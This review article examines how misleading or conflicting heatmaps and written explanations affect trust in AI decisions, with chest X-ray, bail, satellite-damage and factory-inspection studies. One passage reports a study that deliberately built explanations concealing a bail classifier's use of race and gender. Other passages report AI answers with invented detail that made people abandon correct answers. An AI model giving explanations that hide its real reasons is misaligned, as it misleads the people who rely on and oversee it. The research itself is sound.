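# Misleading and conflicting visual and textual explanations: their effect on trust in AI decisions

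## What an AI explanation is, and the ways it can be wrong

An AI explanation is material that a system shows next to its answer as the grounds for it. Such explanations accompany AI systems in medicine, criminal justice and other fields where a person makes the final decision. They are meant to help that person accept the answer when the grounds are good and reject it when they are bad. This is harder when the explanation itself is false, which can happen whether or not the answer is right.

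Suppose a doctor opens a patient's chest X-ray, the kind of image used in many of the experiments, and the system displays the word "pneumonia". That word is the AI decision. A heatmap over the image is red at the bottom of the left lung. The heatmap is a visual explanation, specifically a saliency map, which marks the regions that supposedly influenced the model most. Boxes, pins and highlights are also visual explanations. The sentence under the image, "Hazy density at the left lung base", is a text explanation. Text explanations range from one sentence to a long chain of reasoning.

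The diagnosis, the heatmap and the written explanation can come from different parts of an AI system. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built such a system for *Fool Me Once?*, a study with 85 doctors and medical students. An image network produced the diagnosis, and Grad-CAM, a common technique, computed the heatmap from that network. A separate language component, trained on sentences from real radiology reports, then wrote the text. The diagnosis was one of its inputs, so the text justified an answer that was already fixed. Nothing in this design ensures that the heatmap and the text agree with each other, or that either accurately reflects the patient's condition.

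### Correct, faithful, plausible

Explanation correctness is whether the content of an explanation is true of the case. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists score it from 1 to 7. Faithfulness is whether the explanation reports what actually drove the model's decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept running faithfulness and plausibility together. Each of these properties can fail while the other two hold:

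- **Correctness fails alone.** The model reacts to a shadow at the left base, the heatmap marks it and the sentence describes it as diseased lung. A junior doctor finds this convincing. The shadow is the edge of overlying breast tissue. The explanation is a faithful report of a mistake.
- **Faithfulness fails alone.** The left base does contain pneumonia, the heatmap and the sentence both put it there, and the doctor is convinced. The model, however, got its answer from a marker on the film that tends to appear on images of very sick patients. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point: a model can reach the expected conclusion by another route, which leaves a plausible and correct explanation unfaithful.
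- **Plausibility fails alone.** The pneumonia sits behind the heart, where it is hard to see. The model picked up real signs of it, and the heatmap and sentence report them accurately. The doctor sees only the heart and dismisses the explanation.

Real systems do fail on faithfulness. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) blacked out the diseased region of chest X-rays and retested models on the altered images. MedGemma 1.5, an open medical model, still reported pneumonia in 71.4% of the pneumonia cases, so in those cases its answer did not depend on the patch of lung that a good explanation would cite. The exact figure warrants some caution because the model's rates for five of the seven conditions are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests small groups, and because a black rectangle is an unusual input. But with no image at all, every model tested reported disease every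 time.

Heatmaps can also mark the wrong part of an image. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, first established which region a model's answer depended on. They kept a case only if editing the disease out of that region flipped the answer and editing the rest of the image did not. None of 11 existing methods reliably marked the right region. Grad-CAM's overlap with it (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover) was 34% on one collection of X-rays and 9% on another.

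Experiments on users cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations go with the right answers, yet the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Such experiments can test how people respond to explanations that vary in correctness or plausibility.

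In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "correctness" for what most of the work above calls faithfulness, and they note that much of the technical literature treats the words as synonyms. In their experiment with 200 people, a heatmap with 70% correctness overlaps by 70% with the stretch of data that determined a simulated AI's answer.

Correctness in the sense used here also depends on who judges it. When Sharma and colleagues compared independent readings of the same X-rays, radiologists' agreement on pneumonia was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for air around a collapsed lung. When an explanation of a pneumonia case is labeled "wrong", that is one panel's judgment, and another panel might have scored it differently.

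### Two meanings of "misleading"

In an early study, *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) counted an explanation as misleading if it hid a model's real reasons. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a classifier for bail decisions should and should not use. Race and gender topped the forbidden list, so the researchers built a classifier that used both. It was a set of if-then rules that sorted defendants into risky and not risky. They then generated simpler sets of rules to explain it. One of these left out race and gender and featured earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students had wanted to see. Its predictions matched the classifier's 98.2% of the time.

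Of the participants who saw the classifier's actual rules, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the doctored explanation. Only 41 students took part in this stage, split across four versions, so each percentage is based on about ten people, but the gap is wide enough to be convincing even with groups this small.

A misleading explanation can match a classifier's predictions because facts about people are correlated. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value, but the classifier is permitted to use only one of them. If it uses the forbidden feature and the explanation cites the permitted one, their predictions still agree on every defendant. The explanation therefore gets a perfect score on the usual test, which compares predictions, even though it names the wrong feature.

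An explanation can also be misleading by misstating the evidence in the case. For example, a heatmap might mark healthy lung, or a sentence might put the density on the wrong side. From here on, "misleading" has only this meaning. The distinction matters in practice because a doctor can in principle catch such an error by examining the X-ray closely, whereas reading a defendant's file, however carefully, would not have shown that the bail explanation was misleading.

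### The eight cases

A right decision can come with a wrong explanation, and vice versa. *Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) describes earlier chest X-ray work in which the accuracy of a model's answers diverged from the quality of its explanations. The decision, the visual explanation and the textual explanation can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations.

In this example, Patient A has pneumonia at the base of the left lung. Patient B has no pneumonia, but a small part of the left lung base has collapsed, which also shows up as hazy density. The right lung is healthy in both. The system answers "pneumonia" for both patients, which is right for A and wrong for B.

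| AI decision: "pneumonia" | Heatmap | Sentence | Name of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (patient A) | Right: left base | Right: "Hazy density at the left base" | Everything is right |
| Right (patient A) | Right: left base | Wrong: "Hazy density at the right base" | Modality conflict; correct decision with flawed explanation |
| Right (patient A) | Wrong: right base | Right: "Hazy density at the left base" | Modality conflict; correct decision with flawed explanation |
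| Right (patient A) | Wrong: right base | Wrong: "Hazy density at the right base" | Double misdirection; correct decision with flawed explanation |
| Wrong (patient B) | Right: left base | Right: "Hazy density at the left base" | True evidence, wrong diagnosis |
| Wrong (patient B) | Right: left base | Wrong: "Hazy density at the right base" | Modality conflict |
| Wrong (patient B) | Wrong: right base | Right: "Hazy density at the left base" | Modality conflict |
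| Wrong (patient B) | Wrong: right base | Wrong: "Hazy density at the right base" | Double misdirection |

A text explanation can confuse left and right. Sharma and colleagues give "Right lower lobe opacity", written about an opacity on the left, as an example of text that earns the lowest score for location. On that five-point scale, blinded radiologists gave 3.79 to GPT 5.2 and 3.50 to Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 4.88 for text written by human readers.

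Double misdirection is a claimed effect in which a wrong picture and a wrong text together mislead a user. The term comes from a single experiment. The table marks the cases where the effect could occur. For patient B, the two false explanations support a false diagnosis. A flawed explanation of a correct decision can also do harm, as with patient A, whose doctor may look for disease in the wrong lung.

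Modality conflict covers more cases than the table shows. For patient A, a heatmap on the base of the right lung would conflict with a sentence about the top of the left lung, and both would be wrong. Two true explanations can also point to different evidence if the patient has more than one sign of disease.

Kayser and colleagues used a smaller grid, with one explanation score per case. They called a poor explanation "revealing" when the decision was wrong, because it might expose the error, and "confusing" when the decision was right. They called a good explanation "convincing" when the decision was right and "misleading" when it was wrong. Their use of "misleading" conflicts with the sense adopted above, because it describes a case where the evidence is mostly true and the diagnosis is false, as in the table's row for patient B with both explanations right. They also separated good from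 poor explanations at the median score, so "good" means better than the typical explanation in the study.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person follows the AI decision. The bail study measured trust by asking the law students a yes-or-no question about deploying the classifier. None of them had to decide a case with its help.

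Users' attitudes towards an AI system can conflict with their behaviour when using it. The clinicians in Kayser and colleagues' study ranked the system with text explanations best on average and the one with saliency maps worst. They also thought the saliency-map system was 17% less accurate than the text system, although the researchers had given all versions the same accuracy. Yet when the AI decision was wrong, the clinicians' own accuracy was 6.2% lower with text than with saliency maps. Researchers relying only on a questionnaire would have favoured text explanations and missed the greater harm they did in those cases. Baer and colleagues point out that trust is also distinct from understanding, since a user may trust a system more after an explanation without understanding how it works.

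Reliance can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is following an AI decision that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Both are best expressed as rates, each with its own denominator:

- over-reliance = wrong AI decisions that the user follows ÷ all wrong AI decisions
- under-reliance = right AI decisions that the user rejects ÷ all right AI decisions

Agreement alone is not enough to measure how well people rely on a system. In an invented example, a system gets 14 of 20 decisions (70%) right and 6 wrong. One doctor follows 12 of the right decisions and 3 of the wrong ones, while a second follows all 14 right decisions and 1 wrong one. Both agree with the system 15 times out of 20, but the first doctor has an over-reliance rate of 50% and an under-reliance rate of 14%, while the second doctor's rates are 17% and zero.

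### The AI decision alone as the baseline

The effect of an explanation is the difference between what people do when they see an AI's decision with the explanation and what they do when they see the decision alone. Suppose 60% of doctors accept an AI's wrong diagnosis of pneumonia when it comes with a heatmap, 58% accept it without the heatmap, and 20% diagnose pneumonia without any AI. The AI's diagnosis then adds 38 percentage points, and the heatmap adds 2. Comparing doctors who saw the heatmap with doctors who had no AI would mix the two effects.

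An AI answer can have a very large effect by itself. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that language models tend to get wrong, and the model they used usually got them wrong.

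In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. Across the conditions with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. So besides filling gaps in their knowledge with bad answers, some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence without stakes rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

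Financial incentives helped a little in the last experiment, where the AI answer appeared automatically and some participants won or lost ten cents per answer. Among participants who saw the AI answer, the incentives raised the share of "I don't know" responses from 1% to 7% and accuracy from 7% to 14%. Participants with the same incentives but no AI said "I don't know" 39% of the time and got 27% right.

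None of the experiments added or removed an explanation, so a large shift towards wrong answers can occur without a heatmap or a separate written reason. However, the AI answers ran to a sentence or more and often included invented detail. One said that a film character had a 2007 Fiat 500 and that the car suited her practical nature. It is unknown how large the shift would have been with one-word answers. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments address over-reliance but not under-reliance.

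To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study needs a condition that shows only the AI's decision. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, each clinician read 20 X-rays with only the AI's finding and 20 with each type of explanation. A bare finding has no explanation to score, so the researchers sorted those X-rays by the scores that explanations of the same images had received. This guards against confusing the effect of poor explanations with that of hard images. Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly, because gains in some cases cancelled losses in others. Differences appeared only when the researchers separated right decisions from wrong ones and accounted for the quality of the explanations.

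## Where the idea of double misdirection comes from

The phrase "double misdirection" comes from a short review of earlier research in a paper about tutoring. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, studied people who used AI advice to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. Written reasons or highlighted phrases accompanied some of the advice, but there were no images. In their related-work section, the researchers make four claims about flawed explanations in general:

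1. When an AI decision is right but its explanation is flawed, most people do not immediately doubt the decision. They try to reconcile the explanation with it.
2. Misleading visual cues often persuade people more than errors in text do.
3. A wrong visual explanation and a wrong text explanation can combine to create "double misdirection".
4. When the visual and text explanations conflict, people are more likely to question the AI decision.

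Chen and colleagues make the claims about persuasive pictures and double misdirection in one sentence, which ends with a citation to *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, by Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023). They give no source for the claims about reconciling and about conflict, but those claims are next to that sentence and read like findings of the same experiment.

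Morrison and colleagues don't use the phrase in their paper or its appendix. Another sign that the citation is loose is that Chen and colleagues list the study among those in which experts working with an AI outperformed both the AI and experts alone. Morrison and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, not experts, and there was no AI to outperform. Chen and colleagues revised their paper in January 2026 and presented it at a conference on learning analytics. Later that year, Chen (2026) summarised the tutoring experiment in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* without using the phrase or making any of the four claims.

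### The experiment on satellite images

Morrison and colleagues studied which kinds of explanation help people make decisions about images. The task was to assess building damage, which responders need to do quickly after a disaster. Participants compared two satellite images of the same place, taken before and after a flood, hurricane, wildfire or earthquake, and graded the damage to a building as none, minor, major or destroyed. The images came from xBD, a collection in which specialists had already marked and graded the damage, so participants' grades could be checked against theirs.

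The work had two parts. *Characterizing Human Explanation Strategies to Inform the Design of Explainable AI* had given a first report of the explanation-writing part in 2021. In that part, 60 crowdworkers graded ten pairs of images and explained their grades. They could draw boxes, circles, lines and pins on the images, attach a note to each mark, and write an overall explanation. Their instructions were to convince other participants that the grade was correct. Two researchers then sorted the explanations by the kind of reasoning in them, and four kinds were common enough to test:

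- **Causal explanations** connect the damage to a disaster. For example, there is floodwater around the house, so the water has probably damaged it.
- **Before-and-after explanations** compare the two images, for example by pointing out that only the outline of a building remains.
- **Extent explanations** describe how much of the building is damaged, such as the loss of most of its roof.
- **Whole-scene explanations** argue from the damage across the image, such as the number of other buildings hit.

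In the second part, the researchers showed a selection of these explanations to 60 new crowdworkers and presented them as the work of an AI. This let them test explanations that existing systems could not readily produce. The "AI errors" were therefore honest mistakes by people who were trying to persuade. The visual explanations were hand-drawn marks, not saliency maps, and people may respond differently to a blurred heatmap than to a neat box around a house.

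The new participants first practised on other images and had to grade each one correctly before moving on. They then worked through four image pairs, with a bonus for the half who scored best. For each pair, they received information in five stages:

1. the two images alone
2. the AI's damage grade
3. the marks on the images
4. the note attached to each mark
5. the overall written explanation

At every stage they graded the damage, placed a pin where they thought it was, and rated their confidence. Stage 2 showed the AI decision without an explanation, so the change from stage 2 to stage 5 estimates the explanation's effect.

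The AI's grade was right in three of the four scenarios, which differed in whether its mark was right, partly right or wrong. In the fourth scenario, the grade was wrong. Combining the four scenarios with four kinds of explanation gave 16 combinations. Each participant saw four of these, one from each scenario, so participants did not all see the same errors. Fifteen people saw each combination. The table shows which image pair the researchers used for each combination, identified by its number in the collection.

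| Scenario | Causal | Before-and-after | Extent | Whole-scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right grade, right mark | Hurricane Florence 22 | Socal Fire 193 | Hurricane Michael 530 | Hurricane Florence 104 |
| Right grade, partly right mark | Hurricane Florence 22 | Hurricane Michael 530 | Hurricane Florence 22 | Midwest Flooding 96 |
| Right grade, wrong mark | Hurricane Florence 22 | Mexico Earthquake 8 | Midwest Flooding 96 | Hurricane Michael 530 |
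| Wrong grade | Santa Rosa Wildfire 246 | Hurricane Florence 147 | Midwest Flooding 429 | Midwest Flooding 76 |

### Causal explanations helped in one scenario and hurt in another

When the AI's grade was wrong, people who saw causal explanations did best. Their grades became more accurate between stage 2 and stage 5, while accuracy fell with the other three kinds of explanation. The improvement came mainly at stage 4, when the notes appeared. One participant had graded the damage correctly, switched to the AI's wrong grade and then switched back. This person disagreed with the AI's reasoning but said "it convinced me that my initial assessment was correct".

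When the grade was right but the mark was wrong, location results were worst with causal explanations. At stage 3, when the marks appeared, participants placed their pins less accurately and became more confident. The table gives the p-values for both results, each based on the change from stage 2 to stage 5. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the kinds of explanation really had the same effect.

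| Causal explanations compared with | Accuracy of the damage grade, when the AI's grade was wrong | Accuracy of the pin, when the AI's grade was right and its mark wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Causal better, p = .008 | Causal worse, p = .019 |
| Extent | Causal better, p = .035 | Causal worse, p = .019 |
| Whole-scene | Causal better, p = .001 | No significant difference, p = .275 |

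Morrison and colleagues suggest that people can spot a bad causal argument more easily than other bad arguments because they are used to reasoning about causes. They suggest that the harm arises because people who explain causally tend to mark possible causes of damage, and these marks draw others to the wrong place.

### The images changed along with the explanations

In both scenarios, each kind of explanation came with a different image pair, so comparing causal with extent explanations also means comparing a wildfire with a flood. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It arose because they could use only explanations that the first 60 crowdworkers had written, and some images had no suitable example of a given kind. To account for differences in image difficulty, they compared changes between stages instead of raw scores.

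That adjustment is only partial, because images also differ in how much room they leave for change. The causal explanation of a wrong grade came with a wildfire image in which the building had burnt to the ground, and the two wildfire pairs were the easiest of the ten for the first group. The extent explanation came with Midwest Flooding 429, one of the two hardest. People looking at the wildfire were therefore much more likely to see for themselves that the AI was wrong.

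The appendix gives another reason for caution. Measured from stage 1, before participants saw any AI output, the change in accuracy did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation in the wrong-grade scenario (p = .67). An invented example shows how this can fit with the large differences measured from stage 2. Suppose that 12 of 15 people grade an easy image correctly at first, 6 do after seeing the AI's wrong grade, and 11 do after reading the explanation. For a hard image, the numbers are 4, 4 and 3. Both images end with one fewer correct answer than at stage 1, but measured from stage 2, the easy image gains five and the hard image loses one. The explanation of the easy image looks far better partly because the AI's wrong grade had led more people away from the correct answer, so more could return to it.

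The repair could still be real. In the causal group, accuracy rose when the notes appeared, although the image had not changed. The participant who switched back also said the reasoning was the cause. But no comparison group spent the same time on the images without explanations, so it is unclear how many people would have returned to their first answer just by looking again.

Results from the scenario in which everything was right suggest that the images mattered. There, the gain in accuracy from stage 1 to stage 5 differed significantly between kinds of explanation (p = .005), but the gain from stage 2 to stage 5 did not (p = .511). So the difference probably arose at stage 2, when participants had seen the AI's grade but no explanation. The kind of explanation could not have caused it. Differences between the images could have, as could chance differences between the groups of 15. (The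 appendix also gives .005 for agreement with the AI from stage 2 to stage 5. Since the AI was right, agreement and accuracy are the same thing here, and that figure is probably a copying error.)

The evidence that causal explanations led people to the wrong place is even weaker. The before-and-after explanation in that comparison came with the image Mexico Earthquake 8, in which none of the first 60 crowdworkers had marked the damaged building. If the new participants also missed it at the start, their accuracy could not fall, and any drop in the causal group would look bad by comparison. Those crowdworkers were asked to mark evidence of damage, not necessarily the building itself, so the image may have been easier than their result suggests.

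Two further results in the appendix limit what we can conclude from the drop in pin accuracy. The change in pin accuracy from stage 1 did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation (p = .50), and neither did the extent to which participants' pins came to agree with the AI's wrong mark between stages 2 and 5 (p = .836). Some participants in the causal group did move their pins to the AI's location, but there is no good evidence that causal explanations led to this more than the other kinds did. The researchers describe a "sharp drop" in pin accuracy for the causal group in the body of the paper, but "very small" changes across the scenario in the appendix.

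The appendix lists 32 overall tests for differences between kinds of explanation. Many of them overlap, but one or two would still be expected to fall below .05 by chance. The result for wrong grades (overall p = .001) is less likely to be due to chance than the result for pins (overall p = .01). However, a low p-value cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of its image.

### How the four claims compare with the experiment

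**Reconciling a flawed explanation with a correct decision.** Morrison and colleagues write that causal explanations may lead to "incorrect rationalizations" when the grade is right but the mark is wrong. This is the closest they come to any of the four claims. They suggest that participants who moved their pins may have linked the correct grade to the wrong features of the image, and that this could have affected their later judgments, but they did not test whether this happened.

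Participants' comments give little support to the claim that most people respond this way. Across the four groups, 15 of 60 people pointed out that the AI had not marked a meaningful region, and eight said that the AI had reinforced their grade or made them more confident. Comments were optional, so the others may have missed the error, noticed it and ignored it, or not felt like writing. One participant was pleased that the AI had "helped to direct the pin location instead of a general area", and seems to have accepted the wrong mark without noticing a conflict. Participants also generally rated explanations as less helpful when the mark was wrong than when both grade and mark were right, which suggests that at least some noticed a problem. A later study of bird identification by some of the same researchers offers more direct evidence on correct decisions with flawed explanations.

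Morrison and colleagues did not test whether pictures persuade more than text. That would require pairing a wrong picture with a correct text, and a correct picture with a wrong text, then comparing the results for the same decision. They always paired each crowdworker's marks with that crowdworker's text and showed the marks first. Participants had therefore already seen the marks and answered again before they read a misleading note.

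The pictures and the text also addressed different questions. Each mark showed where the damage supposedly was, which participants had to indicate with their pins, so the mark was as much an answer as an explanation. The text mainly argued for a damage grade. In the causal groups, pins shifted when the marks appeared and grades shifted when the notes appeared, but these shifts cannot be compared on a common scale. Because the text moved people towards the right answer, the experiment does not show how strongly a persuasive error in the text would have moved them away from it.

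Morrison and colleagues report a clear drop in pin accuracy only for misleading marks from causal explanations, so misleading marks were not persuasive in general either. They suggest the reason is that these marks highlight possible causes. That might explain why one kind of mark persuades more than another, but it doesn't address whether marks persuade more than words.

The nearest example of double misdirection is the whole-scene explanation of a wrong grade, shown with Midwest Flooding 76. The AI's mark was also in the wrong place, and the text supported the wrong grade. Participants moved towards the AI on all four of the study's measures of reliance, which covered agreeing with its grade and location and changing their answers to match. Very few ended up with the right grade.

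The share of people who agreed with the AI's location seems to have risen from 6.7% (one of 15) before the marks appeared to 33% (five of 15) afterwards. The researchers write that 6.7% "disagreed" before the marks appeared, but their argument makes sense only if they meant "agreed". With only 15 people, the 33% is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. How far pins moved towards the AI's location did not differ significantly across the four kinds of explanation in this scenario (p = .071).

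This combination shows that people can follow an AI whose decision, mark and text are all wrong, but not that the wrong mark and text did more harm together than either would have done alone. If a wrong mark alone raised the share of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and a wrong text alone raised it by 15, a 25-point rise from both would mean that their effects add up. A 40-point rise would mean that they compound, and a 16-point rise would mean that the mark adds almost nothing to the text. Morrison and colleagues measured only the combined case, on one image pair, so they could not distinguish between these possibilities.

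The AI's grade alone could also mislead people. One participant correctly graded some damage as minor, then saw that the AI had graded it as "destroyed". The participant "looked even harder for a destroyed building" and adopted the AI's grade at stage 2, before seeing any mark or text.

The contrast between whole-scene and causal explanations of wrong grades gave the lowest p-value of the six in the table above, but it does not isolate the effect of the mark. The researchers defined this scenario only by its wrong grade and let the location of the mark vary. The causal explanation marked the right place, while the whole-scene explanation marked the wrong one. The two groups also differed in the kind of reasoning and the image, and any of these three differences could explain the difference in accuracy.

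The causal explanation of a wrong grade is the closest match to the idea that conflict raises doubt. Its mark was in the right place, but its text gave faulty reasons for the AI's grade. Agreement with the AI dropped steeply once participants could read the notes. Someone looking for an effect of conflict might conclude that the correctly placed mark had helped participants see that the text was faulty.

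However, a mark on a building does not show how badly the building is damaged. A note can therefore be wrong about the damage to a marked building without conflicting with the mark. In this case, the text may have conflicted only with what participants could see in the satellite image. Morrison and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the causal argument may not have made much sense. That could have raised doubt even with no mark on the image.

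The scenario with the right grade and the wrong mark could have included a true modality conflict, such as a note describing a collapsed roof when its mark was on an intact house. But the researchers chose those examples by the location of the mark and did not report whether the text agreed with it. The same person drew each mark and wrote its note, so the two may usually have matched.

The experiment's closest approximation to a controlled comparison is the image pair Hurricane Florence 22. Three groups saw this pair with a correct grade and a causal explanation, but the mark was right for one group, partly right for another and wrong for the third. Morrison and colleagues report no significance test across the three groups. Such a test would not have isolated the mark's effect anyway, because each explanation came from a different crowdworker, so the text also differed. All four claims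 are therefore hypotheses, and testing them requires experiments that hold the image and the AI decision constant while varying the visual and textual explanations separately.

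## Misleading visual cues

The satellite-image experiment could not separate the effect of a wrong location mark from the effect of the image it came with. Other researchers have tested the same AI decisions with and without a visual explanation, which makes it easier to measure the effect of a bad one.

A visual cue is misleading if it gives people grounds for a wrong conclusion about the case, or for more confidence in a decision than the evidence warrants. This is broader than the earlier meaning of "misleading", because a picture can lead people astray without misstating the evidence. Three kinds of cue do this in different ways:

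- **A misplaced mark** is on the wrong part of the image. An example is a heatmap on the healthy right lung of patient A, whose pneumonia is on the left. The AI decision itself may be right or wrong.
- **A plausible mark on a wrong decision** is where a careful reader would look anyway. Patient B's left lung base really is hazy, so a heatmap there seems to confirm "pneumonia", although the haze comes from collapsed lung.
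- **An irrelevant graphic** has no bearing on whether the decision is right. A chart of the model's training data next to the X-ray would be one, even if every number in it is accurate.

There are two main proposals for how misleading visual cues do harm. The first is that people look at the marked area and then search the rest of the image less. If so, they should miss things outside the mark, and records of their eye movements should show that they looked there less. The second is that people treat a picture as evidence for a decision even when it proves nothing. In that case, even a picture with no useful information should make them more willing to accept the decision.

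### Highlights that cut a search short

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested the attention proposal with a simulated chocolate factory. Participants inspected photographs of a mould that held 81 chocolate bars. In two thirds of the photographs, one bar had a small fault, such as a hair or a crack. A message before each photograph gave the AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". In half of the AI trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". Participants had five seconds to decide for themselves, while a camera tracked their eyes. The AI was simulated. The researchers chose the verdicts and placed the boxes by hand to control how often each kind of error occurred.

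The first experiment had 30 participants and 90 photographs in each half. The second had another 30 participants and 150 photographs in each half, and the only faults were cracks, the hardest fault to see. In one tenth of the trials, the mould was faulty and the verdict was right, but the box was on an intact bar. The comparison was with matching trials that had no box. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

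| Mould, verdict and box | First experiment, no boxes | First experiment, boxes | Second experiment, no boxes | Second experiment, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, AI right, box on the fault | 19.3 | 5.0 | 32.7 | 1.9 |
| Faulty, AI right, box misplaced | 17.2 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 54.1 |
| Faulty, AI wrong, no box | 23.3 | 25.9 | 43.1 | 50.9 |
| Intact, AI wrong, box on an intact bar | 7.9 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
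| Intact, AI right, no box | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Boxes made a significant difference only in the first two rows. A misplaced box raised the error rate by 10 percentage points in the first experiment and by 25 in the second. The AI's verdict was right in these trials, so every error was due to under-reliance, with the participant passing faulty chocolate that the AI had flagged. In the second experiment, participants did about as badly when a right verdict came with a misplaced box as when the AI labelled a faulty mould okay.

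The eye movements fit the attention proposal well. With a misplaced box in the second experiment, people spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the fault in 53.6% of trials instead of 74.9%, a drop of 21 points, which is close to the 25-point rise in errors. In the first experiment, the drop and the rise were both about 10 points. These averages don't prove that the extra errors came from the trials in which people never looked at the fault, but that is the most likely explanation. Few participants skipped the search altogether. Most stopped too early, and how early varied gradually from person to person.

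Participants may also have taken a box on an intact bar as evidence that the AI's verdict was wrong. In both experiments, 85% of the moulds that the AI called faulty really were. When the box was on an intact bar, however, only half were faulty, because misplaced boxes and false alarms were equally common. Participants who saw an intact bar in the box therefore had good reason to doubt the verdict, but a fault was still likely enough that they should have kept looking. They were not told these frequencies but could have learned them during the experiments.

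Müller and colleagues similarly suggest that people judged the verdict by the evidence the AI seemed to have used, because looking for other evidence took effort. They compare this with a system that labels a photograph "dog" but highlights the grass. People would still accept that label because they can see the dog, but a hairline crack in one of 81 bars is much harder to check.

Boxes still reduced errors overall, from 24.3% to 12.5% across all trials in the second experiment, because most of them were in the right place. Correct boxes reduced errors by 30.8 per 100 trials, while misplaced boxes increased them by 24.8. If these effects stayed constant, boxes would reduce errors on flagged, faulty moulds as long as fewer than about 55% were misplaced (30.8 ÷ (30.8 + 24.8)). The real threshold could be different, since people who kept finding misplaced boxes might start to ignore them.

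This trade-off also appears in the roughly three decades of research on visual cues that Müller and colleagues review. In one study of medical images, the more effective cue did more harm when it was wrong. Complete circles around suspected tumours helped readers find tumours inside the circles more than dashed circles did, but they also made readers worse at finding tumours elsewhere.

The chocolate experiments provide little evidence about how people respond when a wrong decision comes with a plausible mark. When the AI called an intact mould faulty, the box led people to an intact bar, and they could see that nothing was wrong with it. They answered faster than without a box and made no more errors. Earlier researchers found that false cues did lead people to report targets that weren't there in cluttered scenes such as military terrain, where a tree can be mistaken for a person. A hazy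 patch on an X-ray is more like the terrain than the chocolate. The participants in the chocolate experiments were also mostly young people from a university's volunteer pool, and faults were far more common than in most factories.

### Pictures as apparent evidence

Psychologists have found that a picture can make a claim more believable without supporting it. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed people the names of celebrities and asked them to quickly judge a claim such as "This famous person is alive". Some names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, which is no evidence either way. The researchers also tested trivia, and people were more likely to believe that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when the claim appeared next to a picture of a bowl of macadamia nuts. The effect lasted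 up to two days, according to The Jury Expert's *the truthiness of visual evidence* (2013).

Short verbal descriptions had the same kind of effect as photographs, which counts against the idea that pictures are especially persuasive. The researchers speculated that both photographs and words help people come up with "pseudo evidence", according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. For example, someone looking at the nuts might notice a resemblance to a peach stone and count it in favour of the claim. *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) replicated the photo effect several times but found that it depended on the context in which people judged the claims.

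A better-known finding about persuasive pictures has not replicated well. In 2008, the psychologists David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people rated the reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when a brain image accompanied the text. Five years later, Robert Michael and colleagues, including Newman and Garry, published ten attempts to replicate this with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original results, they found that the brain image had little or no effect. The 2008 result therefore doesn't justify concluding that heatmaps persuade people because they look scientific.

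Heatmaps also differ from decorative photographs because they are supposed to reveal how a system reached its answer. A bad one could therefore work as a warning. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this in an experiment with 1,058 crowdworkers, who guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most groups saw an age predicted by the same model, and some of these also saw one of three kinds of heatmap:

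- **The model's own heatmap** mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the areas around the nose and mouth.
- **A spurious heatmap** came from a second model. The researchers had trained it on photographs whose backgrounds they had made lighter or darker according to the person's age. It often marked the background as well as the face.
- **A random heatmap** consisted of blobs near the edge of the photograph and had nothing to do with the face or with any model.

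After the task, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations were.

| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Photograph and predicted age | 8.4 | |
| The same, with the model's own heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| The same, with a spurious heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The same, with a random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

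The predictions made people more accurate, but none of the heatmaps made a significant further difference. Even the random heatmaps got a favourable average rating.

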